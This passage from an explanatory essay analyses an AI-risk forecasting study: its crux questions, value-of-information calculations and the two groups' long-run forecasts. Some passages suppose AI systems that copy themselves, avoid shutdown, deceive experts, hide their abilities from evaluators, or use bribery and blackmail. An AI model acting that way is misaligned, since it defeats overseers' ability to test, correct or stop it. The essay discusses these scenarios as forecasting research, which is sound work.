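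However, the concerned group's version did not list two of the skeptics' points as separate items: that 2100 is too soon for AI to become so dangerous, and that nobody has shown that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people. Individual answers came close to both, but the omission of timing is notable because timing turned out to be one of the main things that divided the groups.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study found a similar gap in the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments. It left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This argument is close to the main disagreement, because each group thought the other's preferred outcome needed a long run of luck. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making the point in the survey, and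 the skeptics may have understood it but not ranked it among the best three.

The test was fairly easy to pass. The institute's researchers sorted the answers into themes and judged the match, and a theme could make the list even if only one or two people in a group had mentioned it. The Adversarial Collaboration Project's standard for its own studies is to ask participants directly whether the other side has understood them, but the institute's researchers did not do this.

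The closest thing to a question about whether participants felt understood was one about their satisfaction with the other group. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned participants, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some people on both sides wrote that their opponents misunderstood them or had their facts wrong. The satisfaction figures are respectable after two months of argument, but they don't show whether participants felt understood, since a person can enjoy a discussion without being understood or feel understood by someone they find exasperating.

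### How much the result can bear

The study makes it hard to believe that these skeptics disagreed because they had not heard the arguments. They spent about two working weeks on the subject, with reading and opponents recommended by people on the worried side, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this kind of explanation "moderate" in the report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, mainly because of who took part.

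The Forecasting Research Institute chose skeptics who had already heard the arguments during four months of the 2022 tournament and kept their low forecasts. Readers of the institute's summary debated how much this selection mattered. One superforecaster, who had taken part in 2022 but not in 2023, thought the result counted against the case for worry, because a long argument is probably weak if careful people with little at stake study it for many hours and still don't believe it. A participant in the 2023 study replied that failing to convince superforecasters picked because they confidently disagreed is very different from failing to convince ones picked at random.

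One of the two domain experts among the skeptics thought the result was still informative, because the skeptics could have raised their low initial forecasts by a few points as they found holes in their earlier thinking, but didn't. The superforecaster added that the 2022 group, whom nobody had selected for skepticism, had not moved toward the worried side either. The two studies partly make up for each other's limitations, since the first had a broader sample and the second a much deeper debate. But neither put an ordinary group of superforecasters through the deeper debate, and some of them might have been easier to persuade than these eleven.

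The same caution applies to the concerned group. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended or approved the experts on that side, and the wider search ran largely through the effective altruism movement. This was a sensible way to find capable advocates, which critics said the tournament had lacked. But people who argue a view well and work among others who share it may be especially unlikely to give it up. They also don't represent AI researchers in general, and neither do the skeptics, most of whom were generalist forecasters rather than AI specialists who doubt the risk.

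The participants may also have understood each other only superficially. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. Karger was doubtful when 80,000 Hours asked him about this. He pointed out that critics can always say people should have engaged more, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. He also said that readers should judge the quality of the recorded arguments for themselves. The study can't settle the point because no one in it spent anything like 1,000 hours, but anyone who still blames a lack of discussion has to explain why the first 80 hours did so little to produce agreement.

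## Which future events did each side say would change its mind?

Two months of argument hardly moved the skeptics in the 2023 study. The Forecasting Research Institute also examined which future events, nearly all of them before 2030, would change participants' estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The concerned group would worry much less if respected AI safety researchers did, and the skeptics would worry more if superforecasters did. The most promising question for bringing opponents closer was whether independent evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the institute's measure, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

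### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

The roughly 250 ideas for cruxes came from the video calls and the forum. Every two weeks the institute's staff picked about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into questions with definite answers, and asked for "flash" forecasts that took about ten minutes each. Three rounds produced 33 questions.

The staff then wrote stricter versions of the strongest candidates, and participants spent about an hour on each. There were four of these longer questions:

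- Will evaluators find by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown?
- Will AI cause two disasters by 2030, the second about ten times as bad as the first?
- Will the US government adopt at least five of twelve AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser, in a list that Open Philanthropy published?
- Will the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070?

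The first three were close relatives of flash questions, which later made it possible to compare people's quick answers with their considered ones.

For every question, participants said how likely the event was and what they would think the risk of catastrophe was if it happened. Together with their overall forecast, those two numbers imply a third, the risk if the event does not happen. Write *u* for the overall forecast, *c* for the chance of the event, *u*₁ for the forecast if it happens and *u*₀ for the forecast if it doesn't. Then:

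*u*₀ = (*u* − *c* × *u*₁) / (1 − *c*)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the overall risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. Futures with such AI therefore account for 9.8 points of her 20% (35% of 28%). The other 10.2 points come from the remaining 65% of futures, so she would lower her estimate to 15.7% if it did not happen.

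The same sum shows when a person's forecasts contradict each other. Someone who puts the overall risk at 1% cannot consistently give a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 50%, because that event alone would contribute 5 percentage points. The institute asked people to revise such answers. Of 647 sets of forecasts, it discarded six that stayed contradictory and seven more that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the event did not happen.

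### How much would one answer teach one person?

Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects their estimate to change once they learn whether an event happens. It depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would change their view. An event is therefore a poor crux if the person thinks it almost impossible, even if it would transform their view, or if it is likely but would leave their view unchanged.

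The institute based its version on the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With base-10 logarithms, a probability of 10% scores −1, 1% scores −2, and 0.1% scores −3, so each tenfold drop in probability lowers the score by one point. This suited a study in which many forecasts were close to zero. Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%, although the second is thirty times as large in percentage points.

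VOI is the improvement in this score that a person expects on the question about catastrophe if they learn the answer to the crux. The calculation starts with the expected cost of holding a forecast *q* when the better-informed forecast would be *p*:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI averages it over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

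VOI = *c* × *D*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*u*₀, *u*)

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes code that follows the institute's and uses base-10 logarithms. For Alice, moving from a forecast of 20% to 28% gives a divergence of 0.00797, and moving from 20% to 15.7% gives 0.00267. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of information (VOI) of 0.0045, the figure Rosenberg and colleagues report.

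That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compared it with the VOI of knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For Alice, that maximum is 0.217, and her question's VOI is 2.08% of it.

Expressing the measure as a share of what each person could learn makes it easier to read and also changes which moves count for more. On the raw measure, a move from 15% to 18% counts almost nine times as much as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, because someone at 0.1% is already nearly certain and has little to learn. As a share, the smaller move counts for more, at 4.9% against 0.8%. The share is better for comparing the two groups because only it does what the researchers wanted from a logarithmic scale.

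### Why a skeptic cannot expect to move far

A low forecast also limits how much a consistent person can expect to change their mind. Their forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A skeptic at 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1% or higher. A 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes the full 0.1% to that average, so the forecast would have to fall to zero in every other case.

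A concerned participant at 25% has much more room to change their forecast. They could consistently, if oddly, see a 77% chance of it falling to a tenth of its present value, provided it would otherwise rise to 100%.

It isn't stubborn of skeptics to expect their views to stay roughly the same, because anything that would greatly alarm them has to be something they consider unlikely. The median skeptic put the risk at 1.3% if AI caused the two escalating disasters, about thirteen times the group's starting median, but gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They are poor cruxes by the VOI measure, but they are the first place to look for what would shock a skeptic.

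### What would move each group?

The table shows the questions with the highest VOI for each group, as a share of the maximum VOI. It leaves out the question about economic growth, which runs to 2070, and the ten-minute version of the evaluators' question. "Risk" means the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers took the median of each column separately, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other the way one person's would be.

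| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned group** | | | | |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |
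| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| **Skeptics** | | | | |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.90% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
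| A leading AI model shows that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 5% | 0.22% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group cared most about events involving alignment and the people who study it. Many skeptics doubted that AI could kill everyone or would seek power, so they would learn more from new lethal technology or an AI that actually behaved dangerously. The median participant in each group gave a 5% chance to a solution to alignment that worked in principle. Such a solution would lower the median concerned participant's risk forecast to 2% but would not change the median skeptic's.

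Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups' top questions do not overlap, apart from each group's interest in its own experts. That conclusion depends on how they ranked the questions. The evaluators' question ranks eighth for the skeptics by raw value of information, but second by value of information as a share of the maximum. It is also among the concerned group's top questions, so the groups had at least one important question in common.

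*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that the two sides valued somewhat different questions, much as the 2023 study had. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, nearly all experts on AI or existential risk, and wrote 75 questions about events that might signal danger. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm from AI. Experts valued those too, but were also interested in alignment. One question experts found informative was whether AI systems would by 2030 shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because only eight superforecasters answered most questions.

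### Each side trusts its own

For both groups, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would watch Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If three of these five researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%. The same news had a value of information of zero for the median skeptic, and seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts. One of them, "Gus", said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and had not convinced Gus so far.

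The concerned group was a little more open to the other side's experts. The question about superforecasters was worth 0.43% of the maximum to the group's median member, still less than a fifth of what the question about alignment researchers was worth.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely treated a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than simply meant to copy their peers. If a careful thinker whose methods they share becomes alarmed in 2029, something has probably happened that would alarm them too. A change of mind is weaker evidence when it comes from someone whose methods they already think are wrong, because that person could easily have changed their mind for another bad reason.

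This is a reasonable way to think, but it makes for disappointing cruxes. "I would worry if superforecasters worried" leaves open what would worry the superforecasters. The skeptics' question about lethal technology has the same weakness, because a panel of superforecasters decides the answer. This reasoning also means that a prominent convert on one side would probably have little influence on the other, unless people could see the evidence behind the conversion.

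### The popular topics that scored zero

Six questions had no value at all for the median person in either group. They asked whether:

- the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself
- the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them
- Democrats and Republicans would divide sharply over whether AI was a priority
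- researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence
- experts in fields such as evolutionary biology and neuroscience would endorse the theory of instrumental convergence

The result for growth surprised the researchers, since people often discuss AI's importance in economic terms. But many participants saw no clear link between 4% growth and the risk of catastrophe, and some pointed out that the American economy had grown this fast in the late 1990s. Others thought growth could suggest either lower or higher risk, because large gains from AI might mean that people had learned to control it well enough to put it to work, or that it was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous.

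Some of these zeros reflect the wording more than the topic. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered to the risk, and the evaluators' question, which is partly about it, did well. But "Ume", a concerned participant, thought four published examples would not be very difficult to produce, so Ume would learn little from seeing them. The zeros are also medians, so at least half the group would learn nothing, but some individuals might still learn a lot.

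Several questions about AI's abilities were only slightly more informative. Both groups thought it more likely than not that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug before 2030. The median skeptic would learn nothing from the answer, and the median concerned participant would get 0.48% of the maximum. The median skeptic would also learn nothing from whether AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the median concerned participant would get 0.29%. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 10%. This fits the 2022 tournament, where people expected similar progress in AI but drew different conclusions about extinction. Impressive results would give these skeptics little reason to change their minds, because many of them already expected AI to become very capable.

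### Which answers would bring opponents together?

The institute also used a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), because a question can be informative to two people without bringing their views closer together. VOD compares how much two people disagree now with how much they are expected to disagree once they know the answer. A question with a positive VOD is called a convergent crux, since the answer should reduce their disagreement on average, and one with a negative VOD is called a divergent crux.

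To measure the disagreement between two forecasts *a* and *b*, the researchers added up what each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other was right:

*J*(*a*, *b*) = *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*)

VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement afterwards:

VOD = *J*(*a*, *b*) − [*c* × *J*(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *J*(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

This requires a single value of *c*, the chance of the event, but the two people usually disagree about it. The institute converted each person's probability to odds and took the geometric mean of the two odds, which is the square root of their product.

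The evaluators' question came out best among the longer questions. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, or a project like it, would conclude that the best models had all three abilities by the end of 2030. They would have to show them in real-world conditions or a close simulation. The typical pair on this measure was a skeptic called "Blake" and a concerned participant called "Yael":

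| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake's 15% means odds of 0.176 to 1, and Yael's 31.5% means odds of 0.460 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.285 to 1, which gives a pooled probability of 22.17%. Their disagreement on the logarithmic measure is 0.493 now. It would be 0.696 if the evaluators found the abilities and 0.401 if they didn't. The average of these two values, weighted by the pooled probability, is 0.466. This is about 5.3% lower than the current disagreement and, apart from rounding, matches the 5.35% reduction that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

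They also say that the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7, a fall of one point instead of 1.2. The published figure seems to come from taking 5.35% off 22.7, but that percentage applies to the gap on the logarithmic scale, not the gap in percentage points.

More importantly, the expected convergence appears because the pooled probability mixes in Blake's lower number. If Yael's own 31.5% probability that the evaluators will find something is right, Yael's average forecast after the answer is 31.5% of 30.5 plus 68.5% of 19.4, or 22.9%, the same as before. Blake's average hardly changes either, so using Yael's probability, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points and grows slightly on the logarithmic measure. Blake thinks the evaluators will probably find nothing and Yael's forecast will probably fall, which gives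 Yael an average of about 21.1%.

The same is true of any pair whose forecasts are consistent. If two people agree on how likely an event is, each one's average future forecast equals their present one, so a question about that event cannot have a positive VOD. A convergent crux must be about something whose likelihood they dispute, because the answer will then surprise one of them more than the other. Riley, another concerned participant, put the chance that evaluators would find the abilities at 55%, while Flint, a skeptic, put it at 1%. For that pair, the question would remove 23% of the disagreement.

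If the evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart than they are now. They would come closer only if the years passed without such a finding and Yael became less worried, and they would still differ by 19 points.

### The questions that would drive them apart

The most divergent crux with an answer by 2030 was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. In the typical pair for this crux, Riley put the risk at 30% and a skeptic called Claire put it at 0.0000001%. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance and would drop to 15% if it happened, which implies a rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire gave it a 1% chance and would keep the same risk estimate either way. Pooling their odds makes the halving less than 5% likely, so Riley will probably become more worried, and the VOD is −10.33%.

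Claire's figure matches the starting forecast that one skeptic later said was a typo for one in a million. Correcting it changes the result only to about −10.8%.

The arithmetic is the same as for Blake and Yael, but the direction is reversed. In both cases the skeptic thinks the event is less likely than the concerned participant does, so pooling their probabilities makes "no" the more probable answer. A "no" would reassure the concerned participant if the question were about dangerous abilities, but alarm them if it were about the researchers. By Riley's own probabilities, this crux would not widen the gap in percentage points.

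Whether some of Muehlhauser's policies would be adopted was another divergent crux, at −7.10% for its typical pair. The concerned group thought adoption was fairly likely and would be reassuring, while most skeptics expected it not to happen.

Very fast economic growth by 2070 came next, at −5.34%. It was also easily the most informative question for the concerned group, worth 8.93% of the maximum to its median member. The median concerned participant gave such growth a 43% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 2%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change. Vincent, a concerned participant, would put the risk at 60%, because such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to do great harm. Stella, in the same group, would put it at 1%. The question counted only production under human control, so Stella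 took growth of 15% as proof that people had learned to control very powerful AI.

Most of the concerned group would become more worried if evaluators found the abilities, but Ume would go from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a hostile AI clever enough to pass such a test would probably hide its abilities, and that people would be unlikely to risk testing it, so an AI that passed would probably be on our side. The evaluators' question, counting both versions, was still the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best question, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without being asked, was best for only seven pairs.

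### Can people predict their own reactions?

Rosenberg and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether people can accurately predict how they would respond to future events, and their own study gives some reasons to doubt that they can.

The clearest example is the question about two escalating disasters. For the event to count, AI would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and then within three years kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk to 37%, which made it one of the group's biggest warning signs. When participants had an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's 25% starting point.

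Either answer is defensible, since such disasters would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. The institute had also clarified the rules for the longer version, so people may not have been answering quite the same question. But individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median could easily move again. People gave an hour's thought to only four of the 37 questions. If the answers to the others are just as unstable, many of the smaller differences between cruxes mean very little.

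The concerned group had also not foreseen that growing public attention to AI would reassure some of them during the study. The closest question was whether at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2030. The group's median forecast would be 25% if that happened and 20.5% if it didn't, so they had expected public concern to be, if anything, a bad sign.

The contradiction may be less stark than it looks, because so many Americans might be that worried by 2030 only if AI had already done something terrible. Participants seem mostly to have answered this way, considering what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. But this makes their answers hard to use afterwards, because the actual event will include details nobody specified, and a person can reasonably say it wasn't the version they had in mind. Participants could then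 easily amend their views, as Kahneman and Treisman kept amending their theories.

The two sides may also have imagined different events when they read the same words. When asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture a machine defying a government, while a skeptic pictures a technicality in a laboratory. Some skeptics expected that if the evaluators answered "yes", it would be because of such a technicality. Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15%, partly because the question left evaluators to decide what counted, and would have gone far lower if it had asked about an AI doing these things unprompted in the outside world. Some of the apparent disagreement about what a crux would mean might disappear if everyone pictured the same event.

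The rankings also rest on a small sample. To see how much they owed to chance, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top two questions, on growth and on alignment researchers, stayed near the top almost every time. The skeptics' top question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but their question on AI regulation beat the one ranked just below it only about half the time. The skeptics' top question also had the most discarded answers, four of the thirteen.

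So the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking. We can be fairly confident that the concerned group cared about alignment researchers' views and the median skeptic did not, but much less confident that a skeptic would learn more from a new international AI agency than from a new US federal law.

The evidence that events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement is also limited, because the institute tested each question separately and never asked how people would react to several surprises at once. Five questions that each closed 5% of a gap would not necessarily close 25% together, since their answers may be correlated. But a skeptic who would dismiss any single surprise might respond very differently if evaluators found dangerous abilities in the same year that an AI was caught interfering in an election.

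Better questions may also exist. McCaslin and colleagues developed questions from interviews and compared those due for an answer by 2030 with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. On average, the interview-based questions were nine times as informative to superforecasters. This shows how much careful design can add, although the popular questions were a weak comparison because nobody had chosen them for this purpose.

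*The promise of conditional forecasting* raises doubt about whether a common list of questions, however well worded, can capture either person's reasoning very well. People who disagree often divide the world up differently. One person may think in terms of how competent institutions are in general, and so treat two questions about governments as the same question, while another sees them as separate and both essential. The post suggests that each person should instead map out the questions that matter to them, then put their own probabilities on the other person's map.

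As a more direct test, McCaslin and colleagues propose going back to forecasters as the answers come in, starting in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would.

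## What did the two groups agree on, and what still divided them?

The participants in the 2023 study expected to learn little before 2030 that would settle their argument. They agreed more when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longer run. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and both saw a substantial chance that it would do severe harm within a thousand years. But the concerned group thought most of the danger would come this century and was largely a danger of extinction. The skeptics spread the danger over many centuries and thought that, at least until 2100, it was mostly of harms short of extinction.

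### What both groups expected

The long-run questions came from a survey that one participant had suggested. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, in the judgement of a panel of American economists. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median skeptic gave a 90% chance of such AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. Karger said in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the 80,000 Hours interview, that he hadn't expected this agreement. He warned that the two groups might still disagree about how capable AI would be by the time it met the definition.

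The survey also asked about six severe outcomes:

- people deliberately use AI to cause human extinction
- AI causes extinction intentionally
- AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect
- AI, or people using it, cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level
- human well-being becomes very low because people use AI to do great harm
- human well-being becomes very low because of AI, without anyone intending it

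"Very low" meant that the median country would score below 4 out of 10 when its people rated their own lives. Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.

The median skeptic put the chance of at least one of these outcomes within a thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. Those figures are close for two groups whose estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed more than a hundredfold. Still, at least three-quarters of the concerned group were more pessimistic than the median skeptic.

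Several skeptics also said that even the low risk they forecast was too high. Blake gave a 1.5% chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity within a five-year period, and called this "low but still exceptionally worrisome". Blake considered both a 1% and a 25% chance of such a disaster "too damn high" and saw no reason for governments to respond to them differently.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, had often heard people say they weren't worried because researchers would make AI safe or governments would control it. She took the survey to mean that skeptics mainly expected things to take longer to go wrong, which would justify many of the same precautions with less urgency. Her reading is partly right, but the similar totals hid other differences besides timing.

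### Similar totals, different centuries

The survey also asked when the severe outcomes would happen. These are the median forecasts:

| At least one severe outcome | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' forecasts for the three periods add up to 39.6%, although their headline figure is 30%. The two figures can differ because the medians for each period need not add up to the median of the totals. Suppose three people forecast two periods, and give 10% and 2%, 2% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each period is 10%, which adds up to 20%, but the median of their totals is 12%. The headline figures of 30% and 40% come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding the periods instead would make the two groups look almost identical, at 39.6%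 and 39%, so the exact size of the remaining gap doesn't mean much.

The two groups differed much more clearly on timing. About nine-tenths of the concerned group's total falls before 2100, compared with about a fifth of the skeptics'. But the skeptics still thought the danger per year was nearly as great this century as it would ever be. Their forecast averages about 0.1 percentage points a year until 2100, slightly more in the following century, and only about a quarter as much after that.

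The groups disagreed even more about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "Never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they thought the change was less than 50% likely ever to happen. Some participants pointed out that such a change would not necessarily be bad.

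To understand why the skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 and then another 350 years of human dominance, the institute read their written explanations and called three of them. They expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that AI would need physical skill to gain power over physical resources, and that this skill would come much later than mental skill. Two of them doubted that AI could learn enough from text, and said they would change their views on AI progress if it could learn from sensory data as humans do.

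The concerned group thought AI would face far fewer obstacles. Quentin pointed out that an AI could act through people, by bribery or blackmail, or do much of what it needed through computers. Teshi expected human-level AI to speed up research and soon produce AI far beyond that level. The two groups could therefore agree on powerful AI by 2100 because most skeptics saw it as only an early stage of a long process, while most of the concerned group saw it as nearly the last stage.

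### Similar totals, different harms

The survey's answers about particular outcomes show another difference. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100, leaving out a small "other" category:

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
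| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being because of AI, without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI in wide use, middling well-being | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in wide use, high well-being | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI built but not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI not built | 10% | 12% |

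Low well-being makes up more than four-fifths of the risk of severe harm that the skeptics forecast before 2100, and extinction less than a hundredth. For the concerned group, extinction makes up about two-thirds. The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a worldwide surveillance state. Someone who mainly fears such misuse would want to limit what governments can do with AI, while someone who fears an AI with its own goals might want governments to have much more control over it.

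The survey did not break down the harms after 2100, so it doesn't show how much of the skeptics' later risk is extinction and how much is misery. That makes it weak evidence that they shared the concerned group's main fear on a longer timescale. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* summarises the result as a real chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years, even according to some skeptics. That summary is fair only if "catastrophe" includes a world where everyone survives but most countries are very unhappy.

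The concerned group was also more hopeful about the best outcome. Its median forecast for the chance of high well-being (above 8 out of 10) was 38%, nearly three times the skeptics' median. The skeptics gave more weight to a future in which AI was widespread and life was neither wonderful nor terrible. The concerned group generally expected AI to change life enormously, for better or worse, while the skeptics expected less change.

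Skeptics also thought it much more likely than the concerned group did that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, whether by choice, because of cost or for some other reason. This would remove much of the danger without anyone solving the technical problem of aligning it. But the skeptics disagreed among themselves, and at least a quarter put the chance at 4% or less, no higher than the concerned group's median.

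The groups also still differed widely on how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity. The skeptics put the probability at 1%, and the concerned group put it at 32%.

### Would AI have a reason to kill everyone?

Much of this gap comes from a disagreement about goals. The skeptics accepted that an AI could develop dangerous goals but saw no compelling reason to expect those over the many others it might have. One skeptic, Gus, thought an AI might be happy doing pure mathematics forever. He put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some other skeptics would find this high. Others argued that violence and deception have serious drawbacks even for a very capable AI, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

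The concerned group replied that an AI could come into conflict with people without hating them, because nearly any large project takes energy and materials, and people are already using Earth's. Flint, a skeptic, suggested that an AI that needed resources should leave Earth quickly, because nearly all resources are elsewhere. Xander answered that the AI would be shortest of resources when it began to expand, so that would be the worst time to leave Earth's resources to humans.

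Blake asked who would ever try to hunt down every last cockroach. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superior species must want to exterminate inferior ones, but it doesn't answer Xander, because humans have wiped out many species unintentionally by taking over their habitats. The skeptics' better reply is that an AI might have only limited goals. Stella answered that someone will eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal, and that AIs kept safe by strict limits on what they can do may be unable to stop it.

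### How to think about something that has never happened

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that some of the disagreement was about more than AI. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it would be extraordinary for a species hundreds of thousands of years old to die out within decades, while the concerned group thought the same of humans continuing to live safely alongside something much smarter than they are.

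The skeptics started from how the world usually changes. New technologies take a long time to spread, people hold on to old ones, and confident predictions of disaster usually fail. Blake mentioned the panic over Halley's Comet, the famines predicted in *The Population Bomb* and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, but admitted that nuclear war was still an open question. This is a strong argument against trusting any particular story of doom, but only survivors can compile such a list, so it would contain no extinctions even if the danger had been considerable.

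The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Humans had nothing against these animals and were only more capable. The comparison is useful because it involves a difference in intelligence, unlike a comparison with a computer bug. Its weakness is that it is a single precedent, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast after finding the record less bleak than they had thought.

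The two groups also disagreed about which outcome needed a long run of luck. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the skeptics' way of reasoning "default-success". It treats extinction as a series of steps and multiplies their probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

Five steps with a 25% chance each would give about 0.1%, the skeptics' starting median. Teshi's side, the concerned group, reasoned by "default-failure" and multiplied the chances of the things that had to go right for people to survive. Four such things with a 93% chance each would give a 75% chance of survival and a 25% chance of extinction, which was the group's starting median.

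Neither calculation contains an error, and neither input looks unreasonable, so the answers differ mainly because the two groups chose different things to multiply. The skeptics' method gives too low an answer if the list leaves out other routes to extinction, or if the forecaster treats the steps as independent when one failure makes the next more likely. The concerned group's method gives too high an answer if some of its requirements are not necessary, for instance because people could recover from an early failure. A careful forecaster should do the calculation both ways and be concerned if the answers differ as much as they do here, by a factor of 250.

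They also differed over how far to trust an argument with several steps and no direct evidence. Stella, although in the concerned group, put the skeptics' case well, saying that the arguments for extinction depend on long chains of reasoning about vague ideas such as "intelligence", and that such arguments are often wrong. Wesley, also in that group, denied that the case was so complicated, arguing that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, that they seem to be making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want.

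The words "if it wanted to" in Wesley's short version contain most of what the skeptics disputed. But waiting for direct evidence is dangerous when that evidence might be the disaster itself. Everyone in the study agreed that both ways of reasoning sometimes fail. Nobody knows which works better for questions like this, and the institute's list of future research includes whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately.

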